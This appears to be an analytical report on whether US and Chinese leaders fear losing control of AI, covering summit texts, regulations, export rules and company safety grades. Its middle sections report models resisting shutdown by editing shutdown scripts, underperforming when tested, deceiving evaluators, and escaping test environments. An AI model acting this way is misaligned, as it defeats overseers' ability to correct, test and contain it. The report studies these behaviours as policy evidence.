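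That conversation was also short. The meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the leaders also had tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported. China's summary includes no such agreement, but it does include one to draft an "action plan" (行动计划) for a stable relationship, without mentioning AI.

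The Chinese summary shows a slight change in Xi's wording that points towards risks from the AI itself. In September he had paired human control with preventing abuse, which could be read as mainly about criminals and hostile states. In November he paired it with safety risks, did not mention abuse, and made both a joint task for the two countries. *Anquan* (安全) covers security as well as safety, so this could still include hackers.

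The presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the rest as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. The reported contents do not include human control of nuclear launches. The presidents passed up an easy opportunity to add Russia's agreement to the one China and the United States had reached on this two years earlier. Putin may have objected, or nobody in the room may have thought of it, which would be a bad sign for how much the leaders care about the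 subject.

### Whether the dialogue met, and what comes next

The September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in November, and Bessent expected it to be substantial. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release.

It isn't clear that this happened. Neither China's summary nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The Korean agency Yonhap had interpreted the promised "exchange" as the presidents' meeting itself, in a report carried by IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If so, the two governments kept their promise, but through a conversation between two politicians that gave engineers no chance to compare tests.

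The Board of Trade, created at the same summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and said that a working group on farm goods would meet soon. Progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, as George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng. But the two governments have shown they can follow a summit promise with a meeting that has a date and an agenda, and they have not yet publicly done so for AI.

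Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce seem likely to wait for that meeting. Ng says the truce expires on 10 January. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. A small outcome would be the most informative, such as a published definition of an incident, named officials on each side of the channel, or a Chinese text that confirms what Bessent said about military force.

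### One sentence with two meanings

Diplomats often agree on wording because each side can interpret it in its own way. In the English text of the 1979 joint communiqué that established relations between Washington and Beijing, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which is closer to "recognise". More than forty years later, each government still quotes its own version.

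The phrase "human control" is even more open to interpretation, since it can refer to engineering, to the command of weapons or to the Communist Party's authority over information. An American and a Chinese official can sign the same sentence even if one of them has never thought about a system that resists being shut down.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch, November 2024 | People control the decision | The same |
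| Talks, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Xi keeps to "artificial intelligence" |
| Military AI, November 2026 | A human in every major operation | Not mentioned |

A shared text proves that neither government found the words too embarrassing or too restrictive to accept. That rules out some extreme positions. For example, Chinese leaders would have been unlikely to join the Bletchley Declaration if they had regarded the whole subject of AI control as an American trick. A shared text also gives officials on both sides permission to work on the subject.

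A weak joint text doesn't show how worried the more worried side is, because two governments can only agree on what the less willing one will accept. The documents from September and November might look much as they do if Xi were badly frightened and Trump were not, if the reverse were true, or if neither side feared losing control of AI.

An agreement would be better evidence of whether leaders fear losing control of AI if it specified what would violate it. The statement "AI must remain under human control" has no obvious violation, because a government can always describe its own systems as controlled. Suppose instead that each government promised to tell the other within 24 hours if an AI system left its test environment without permission. Failing to report an escape in time would clearly break that promise. To sign it, the two governments would have to admit that such escapes happen,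 accept an obligation that could embarrass their best companies, and agree on what losing control means. Nothing the two countries have published so far comes close to such a commitment.

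## What each government has done, and at what cost

Each government's domestic measures are better evidence of its fears than joint texts. A joint text can only go as far as the less willing government allows, but each government can regulate its own laboratories without the other's consent. A domestic measure suggests a fear of losing control of AI if it aims to prevent that, is binding, and requires the country to give up growth, money or a technological advantage. Most of the measures so far have a different aim or bind nobody.

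### China's framework, version by version

TC260, the standards committee, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that even the first version gave substantial attention to the risks of the most advanced AI. That version states that nobody can rule out a future in which AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control.

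Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. A commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was about threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, describes some of these dangers as having already begun. It says AI shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself and so speeds up its own progress. It warns that the speed and direction of that progress "may exceed human anticipation and control", in the English wording that MIRI quotes. It also says some current models "actively deceive evaluators", hide their real abilities or refuse instructions.

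A boxed note in the same chapter cites industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment into real systems to improve their scores, which sounds like the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The drafters warn that such behaviour could let AI evade human intervention and make safety tests unreliable.

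These passages describe loss of control in the engineers' sense, and a regulator worried only about rumours and foreign spies would have had no reason to include them. But they take up a small part of a long document, and they fall under the broad category of "inherent" risks. The drafters use the same category, a few pages after the note on shutdown, to complain about countries that cut off the supply of chips through export controls. They also call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and ask officials to leave room for mistakes.

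The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. Regulators can still use it as a standard when they assess companies, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen adds that companies that follow it will find it easier to win users' trust. Companies also helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so it's unlikely that much of it would hurt them.

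China has gone a little further with AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines instructing developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions, The Straits Times reports. Ministry guidelines carry more weight than a committee's framework, though they rarely include fines of their own. Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. Its standards only allow developers to commission outside assessments.

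### What Chinese companies must test for

China's binding AI rules show what its government is prepared to enforce. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to promote "positive energy", and its 2023 rules on deepfakes require labels and real-name registration. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the regulator proposed rules for generative AI so strict that developers would have had to guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything in their training data. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was much softer, as Singer and Sheehan describe. The government gave up some control over content so that its companies could catch up with OpenAI.

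The final rules require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence opinion. TC260 set out what to assess in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became a national standard. The document lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the system, and the others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and when its staff check a random 1,000 of them, at least 98% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

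That standard mentions loss of control in an introductory passage, which advises companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But none of its 31 risks corresponds to loss of control, and no test question has to check for it.

The pass mark would make little sense for a test of loss of control. A company can pass with 20 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which is tolerable if the worst result is a rude or seditious remark, but not if a system escapes from its laboratory once in every 50 attempts. A model could also get full marks by behaving well whenever it noticed a test, which is the behavior described in the boxed note in version 3.0.

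The binding rules leave another gap because they cover only services offered to the public in China. A laboratory that builds a powerful system and uses it only internally doesn't have to assess it under them. OpenAI's agents were being used only internally when they broke out in July 2026.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology acknowledged that foreign tests look more at the dangers of the most advanced AI and at malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The academy tested 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and faulty code. Testers without expert skills got working attack code in about a third of their attempts.

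### Emergency plans, an unwritten law and money

In February 2025 the Chinese leadership issued a new national emergency plan, which tells ministries and provinces how to prepare for disasters. It requires officials to watch AI safety, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Concordia AI counted it among the high-level plans on public safety that mentioned AI that winter. The mention matters more than a similar passage in a TC260 framework would, because provincial officials have to carry out the plan. But the plan lists nearly everything that could go wrong in a country, and it doesn't specify that the danger is AI escaping control. A large data leak or an AI-driven panic would also count. Adding an item to the list also requires very little of the leadership.

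A clause on AI in China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also promotes AI while promising to supervise it. The clause supports AI research and computing infrastructure as well as better monitoring of risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets it as a sign of continued attention to the subject.

A comprehensive AI law would allow Beijing to do more. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of two groups of scholars that wrote model laws, has argued that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have clear legal authority to suspend the development or use of such systems. But according to Concordia AI, Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers that the country needs a comprehensive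 law now. In August 2026 the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, a stage that comes before drafting.

The Communist Party can halt a laboratory without a law authorizing it, as it has halted whole industries. Such a law would still be useful, because officials would have to decide in advance what should trigger a halt and who would check whether that condition had been met. Their answers would also show whether the leadership had thought seriously about an AI system that doesn't follow its developers' instructions.

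China publishes no total for state spending on AI safety research, so the amount is hard to estimate. Some of the money goes through state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of grants for basic research, included the safety of large models in a small programme on generative AI that it announced at the end of 2023. CnAISDA seemed to have no budget of its own in 2025. Spending on building AI is much easier to find. In January 2025 state investors set up a fund for the AI industry with about 60 billion yuan, more than $8 billion. Spending on safety could be comparable only if large sums had gone unnoticed.

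### Limits on exporting Chinese models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Beijing had imposed these limits, they might have looked like its first expensive precaution. Chinese laboratories earn little from chatbots at home and depend increasingly on customers abroad, as Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that month.

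China's commerce ministry was considering simple licences for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Those penalties would protect valuable technology, which is a separate matter from whether AI systems obey people.

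Graylin saw three possible reasons why laboratory heads in Shanghai had felt no pressure to close their models. They might not have heard yet, officials might disagree with one another, or the planned limits might be narrower than the reports suggested. The third now looks right, at least for the proposal that the ministry published on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, gives the main points:

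- The draft restricts or bans the export of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.
- Foreign customers can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt, and new open-source exports get simplified licences.
- Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, before the final rules. The public could comment until 15 November.

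The draft's outright bans cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Any government would want to keep that technology secret. The draft also covers solar cells and gene therapies, so its controls are not limited to technologies that people fear could escape human control.

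One reason the ministry gave comes closer to a fear of losing control. It said the limits were partly meant to stop the misuse of AI, including systems that could write and modify malicious software by themselves and threaten critical infrastructure. A program that rewrites itself and spreads would be hard to stop, whoever launched it. But the exemptions don't fit a fear of such systems escaping. Serving foreign customers would not make a model on a server in Hangzhou any less likely to escape. Open release should worry officials even more, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, yet the ministry made licensing easier for that kind of export.

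Several other motives explain the draft better. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times, says it will stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Beijing was also investigating Manus, a Chinese AI start-up with ties to Meta, over its attempt to leave the country, so officials had a recent reason to worry about companies taking their technology abroad. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. That would help China negotiate with the United States, which restricts its access to chips.

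Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, thinks tighter rules and a willingness to slow model releases make sense because Beijing expects the AI race to last a decade and can accept a delay of a few months. In Schaefer's view, the goal is to own the AI that developing countries run on. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote in Tech Policy Press that a strict ban on open models would throw away the goodwill and publicity they bring China, as well as their ability to undercut expensive American models. The Jamestown Foundation expects "tiered governance" (分级管理), with more limits on the strongest models. The October draft sorts models mostly by the knowledge they contain and the users they serve. If a future top tier depended instead on what a model might do without its operators' consent, that would be new evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI.

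So far the burden has been small. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

### The American order of 2023 and what replaced it

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that was binding on companies and aimed partly at preventing loss of control. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred million billion billion) operations had to tell the government, explain how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human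 control through deception, as well as models that helped people make weapons or hack.

The cost to companies was low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the best model at the time, with about a fifth of the computing power that triggered the reporting requirement. Companies already ran safety tests and could keep training whatever the results. The order is moderate evidence that someone in the Biden administration worried about loss of control, but it doesn't show that anyone was ready to slow the industry down.

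Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports under the order but had not finished it. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything done under the order and remove whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Reporting would have cost the companies very little, and a leader who privately feared losing control of AI would have had a reason to keep the requirement. The repeal is therefore stronger evidence against such a fear than refusing an expensive precaution would have been. But Trump may not have considered the reporting requirement at all, since he had promised during the campaign to scrap the whole order and revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day.

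The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. Biden's officials had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that agents built on them were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by outsiders as agents built on American models.

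Here the change of name did reflect a change of purpose, because the government had dropped loss of control from the list of things the centre was meant to prevent. The agreements with companies continued, and staff who test a model's hacking skills still learn something about what it could do if it escaped human control.

The administration's main policy statement came a month later. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains more than 90 recommendations, most of them about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. One section calls for research into interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help. The plan acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work. It treats this as a problem because unpredictable AI is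 difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and doesn't warn that such a system might escape.

Generals who can't trust an AI system want much the same research as scientists who fear losing control of one, so a government can fund that research without sharing the scientists' fear. This part of the plan is probably the most useful thing the administration has proposed on loss of control, but it is weak evidence that anyone was afraid of it.

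The only binding American rules that clearly cover loss of control are state laws. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. They must also report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. China's rules on public chatbots don't cover such internal models. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which the companies can easily afford. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

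### Three weeks in June 2026

The administration became more willing to intervene after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking American companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. The tests were voluntary and covered the models' ability to exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Later that month Anthropic released Fable, which FDD describes as a reportedly safer version of Mythos, without submitting it for testing. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using either model. It lifted the controls after about three weeks of talks, and has since tried to get OpenAI to accept the same kind of screening.

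No other step by either government has cost one of its own leading AI companies as much. It was binding on a company that America's lead depends on, and it is evidence against the view that Trump's government would never restrain AI.

But it restricted only foreigners' access, and Americans could go on using Fable and Mythos. Someone who feared that the models would escape their operators' control would have wanted tests or stronger containment, whoever the customers were, because a model can escape from an American user as easily as from a French one. Restricting access by nationality makes sense if the worry is that hostile states or criminals will use the models to break into American systems. The Commerce Department may also have wanted to punish Anthropic for ignoring the new order so that other companies would comply, but that isn't a fear of losing control of AI either.

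If the testing scheme lasts, it could still become a precaution against loss of control. Once officials have a month with each new model, they could test it for deception or attempts to avoid shutdown as well as for hacking skills, though the rulebook doesn't yet require this.

### A task force and a pile of bills

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the name reveals little. The choice of Clayton suggests slightly more. An intelligence director deals with foreign threats and secrets, while the government's specialists in testing models work for the Commerce Department, so the appointment suggests a worry about what China might do with AI, or steal. Trump created the force three weeks after calling fears of an AI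 takeover a hoax, so it at least shows that he thought AI needed more of the government's attention.

Members of Congress have proposed much more. As of 4 December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

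- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow, although most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

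The last of these comes closest to what a government afraid of losing control would do. Evaluators inside a company could see systems that it had not released, and liability for unintended actions deals with AI that doesn't do what its makers want. Limits on the growth of AI's abilities would cost the companies money and reduce the country's lead over China.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine argued that the bill's definitions would make some of today's AI illegal. A narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, has since become one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress.

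None of these is law, and neither is the earlier bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, which would fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing advanced AI outside a federal testing programme. Members give up little by sponsoring a bill, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. The bills are good evidence that a few members take the danger seriously, but both parties have had the chance to pass something similar since 2025 and have not, which suggests that the American government as a whole does not. The Democrats who take over both chambers in January will find it easier to bring such bills to a vote, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto.

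### What each government has been willing to pay for

| Measure | Aimed at loss of control? | Binding? | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | No, mainly at content | Yes | Assessments and slower launches, softened to help growth |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Partly, and more clearly each year | No | Almost none |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | AI safety in general | On officials | Very little |
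| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly | Weakly | Some engineering work |
| Draft export limits, October 2026 | No, mainly at secrets and hacking | Registration only, so far | Small |
| **United States** | | | |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Partly | Yes, until January 2025 | Paperwork |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | Partly at first, then mainly at hacking and weapons | No | A small budget |
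| AI Action Plan, 2025 | One research proposal | On agencies | Very little |
| Testing order, June 2026 | No, at hacking | No | Up to 30 days' delay |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No, at foreigners' access to hacking tools | Yes | Three weeks without foreign users |
| Bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, in several | Not law | None |

Fear of losing control of AI has not led either government to give up anything it badly wanted. The measures that directly address this danger are either guidance or bills, and those that required a sacrifice had other purposes.

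Both governments have imposed large losses on their own companies when something frightened them enough. Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped Ant Group's flotation at the last minute and wiped out a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Singer and Sheehan explain that political control was a large part of the reason. Strong economic growth in 2021 made these losses easier to bear, and China's leaders have less room to impose them today. To stay ahead of China, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling one type of chip there in April 2025, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in a single quarter. These cases are the best support in either country's domestic record for the view that Beijing and Washington fear different things.

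A government that fears losing control of AI might try to prevent it in secret, or in ways that require no sacrifice. Neither can be ruled out, particularly in China, where officials can telephone a laboratory and leave no record. But the laboratory heads in Shanghai told Graylin that they regarded safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that the existing rules were already a burden. If they had been under secret pressure to contain their models, they would probably have described their situation differently or avoided the subject.

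### If the danger still seems distant

Leaders might sincerely fear losing control of AI but give up little to prevent it because they think the danger is years away. There is good evidence that some Chinese advisers have seen the danger this way. In its November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave loss of control a "medium-low priority". It judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The academy's president, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo two months later at the session where Xi mentioned technology getting out of control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

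The objection is partly right. A government that expects trouble in 2035 has no reason to halt its laboratories in 2026, so the absence of a halt is little evidence of whether it is afraid. But it does have a reason to prepare. To use invented numbers, a leader might put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% this year and 3% a year from 2032 onward. Stopping the best laboratories for a year now would cost a great deal and remove very little risk. It would cost almost nothing to pass a law now that allowed the government to stop them in 2032, train inspectors, and agree on what should set off an alarm. All of these take years, so a leader who took the distant danger seriously would have started already.

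China has started on some of this. It has a framework that specialists revise every year, an emergency plan that mentions AI and guidelines on how to interrupt an agent. That is roughly what the academy recommended. One would expect roughly the same from leaders who think the danger is real but remote, but also from a state that plans for every conceivable disaster. Beijing has left out the more demanding preparations, such as compulsory tests for deception and the legal power to suspend development that Zhou proposed.

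The American record fits the objection less well. Trump's administration removed a reporting requirement that imposed little burden and took loss of control off its testing centre's list of priorities. It then tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A president who thought the danger was real but ten years off would have gained little from any of this. The administration's research proposals and testing scheme are useful preparations, but it justified them by citing military needs and the threat of hacking.

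The belief that the danger is distant has also become harder to hold. When the academy ranked its priorities, it could call AI that resists its operators a future problem. Ten months later TC260 was describing models that had refused to shut down, and in August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment. That month Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that its own measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed key thresholds. If Chinese leaders believed their advisers in 2025, they should now be giving loss of control a higher priority, and the place to look for evidence of that is the requirements of the compulsory tests.

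## What Chinese AI companies have promised and what they do

Chinese officials can pressure companies without writing a rule, so what China's AI companies do offers another clue to its leaders' worries. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and its valuation depends partly on the expectation of state support. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual report. Companies also see what a new model does before officials can. If a model frightened its engineers, some of that fear should affect what the company tests, publishes or delays.

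This is indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders think. A company might neglect loss of control because its managers are busy catching up with OpenAI, and Xi might not know. But Chinese companies watch closely for what officials want. If nearly all of them neglect the same danger, probably no senior official has told them to take it seriously.

### The Seoul promises

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to safety promises at the AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. Singer writes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit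 but that none of them signed there.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set a threshold for intolerable severe risk, check how close its models came to it, and explain what it would do if a model crossed it. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

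The text never mentions loss of control, and the companies could choose which severe risks to cover. The promise about development is still relevant, because a system can escape from a laboratory before anyone releases it. No group of Chinese companies has since signed a document containing a similar promise.

Zhipu did not keep its promise to publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests advanced AI, lists the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, and none is Chinese. Five other original signatories are missing from the list, including IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies. But Zhipu still had not published a framework by mid-2026, after more than a year of extra time.

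### The Chinese promises

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a group guided by China's industry ministry, released a Chinese set of promises with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign. Some of the wording is so close to the Seoul text that Singer thinks the drafters worked from it. He adds that Beijing often produces its own version of an international idea shortly before joining the international one.

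Companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) promised to set up safety teams, have experts try to break their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public what their models can and can't do. They also agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if a model became too dangerous. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies a few years earlier.

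Only the last of the six promises comes close to addressing loss of control. In it, the companies promise to research security risks in new applications, "including potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. They would study the uncontrollable elements but not necessarily prevent them. On testing, the text gives priority to how models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where the likely problem is a wrong answer. The preamble describes self-discipline as key to earning the world's trust, which supports the sceptics' view that Chinese safety talk is partly aimed at foreign audiences.

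The alliance revised the text in July 2025, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. By then Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had also joined. The new version adds a promise to take part in international discussions and strengthens the one on assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. The one promise that had touched on loss of control became vaguer, because the drafters replaced its mention of agents and robots with "frontier" risks, which they did not define. A new website listed 43 ways companies were carrying out the promises, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any particular company did.

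Nobody enforces the alliance's texts, but they can lead to binding rules. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups helped write an industry pledge that became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the industry ministry had been preparing rules on loss of control in mid-2025, a clearer clause about it in an alliance text would have been a natural first step.

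### Red lines from Shanghai

The most specific Chinese document for AI developers came from a state-backed laboratory. At the same July 2025 conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers. Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the manipulation of people are mostly forms of misuse. The other four concern what AI systems might do themselves:

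- carry out AI research without human control;
- deceive people strategically;
- copy themselves;
- collude with one another.

Each danger has a red line that no model should cross and a yellow line as an early warning. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, crossed the yellow lines for deception and self-replication.

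The four dangers on that list are close to what engineers mean by loss of control, and the Chinese state was paying people to measure them. But the framework is only a guideline, and Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Beijing has supported research on loss of control without requiring companies to use the results, as one might expect if its leaders find the danger interesting but not urgent.

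### The grades

The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- overall, and DeepSeek failed.

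| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | No |
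| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The existential safety column covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems and its safety research. All three Chinese companies failed, but so did two American companies, Meta and xAI, and the French company Mistral. Three other American companies are ahead of everyone else, but the grades don't show a general difference between the two countries.

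Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include unsafe answers, privacy and watermarking. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which is mostly about testing for dangerous abilities, and the reviewers found little of substance to assess. Chinese companies therefore did best on the problems that their regulators already police. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' marks for safety frameworks largely to the regulatory environment. They called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

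That fits what laboratory heads told Graylin in Shanghai the same month, when they described safety as obeying the rules. It is good evidence that officials press companies about content and everyday harm. If officials had also pressed them about AI that resists its operators, a company eager to please would have had something to show the reviewers.

The institute has campaigned for caution for years, and its method rewards companies that publish a lot. The reviewers credited Z.ai with useful preparations for incidents and for threats from AI it uses internally. They found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

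### Five minutes with a chatbot

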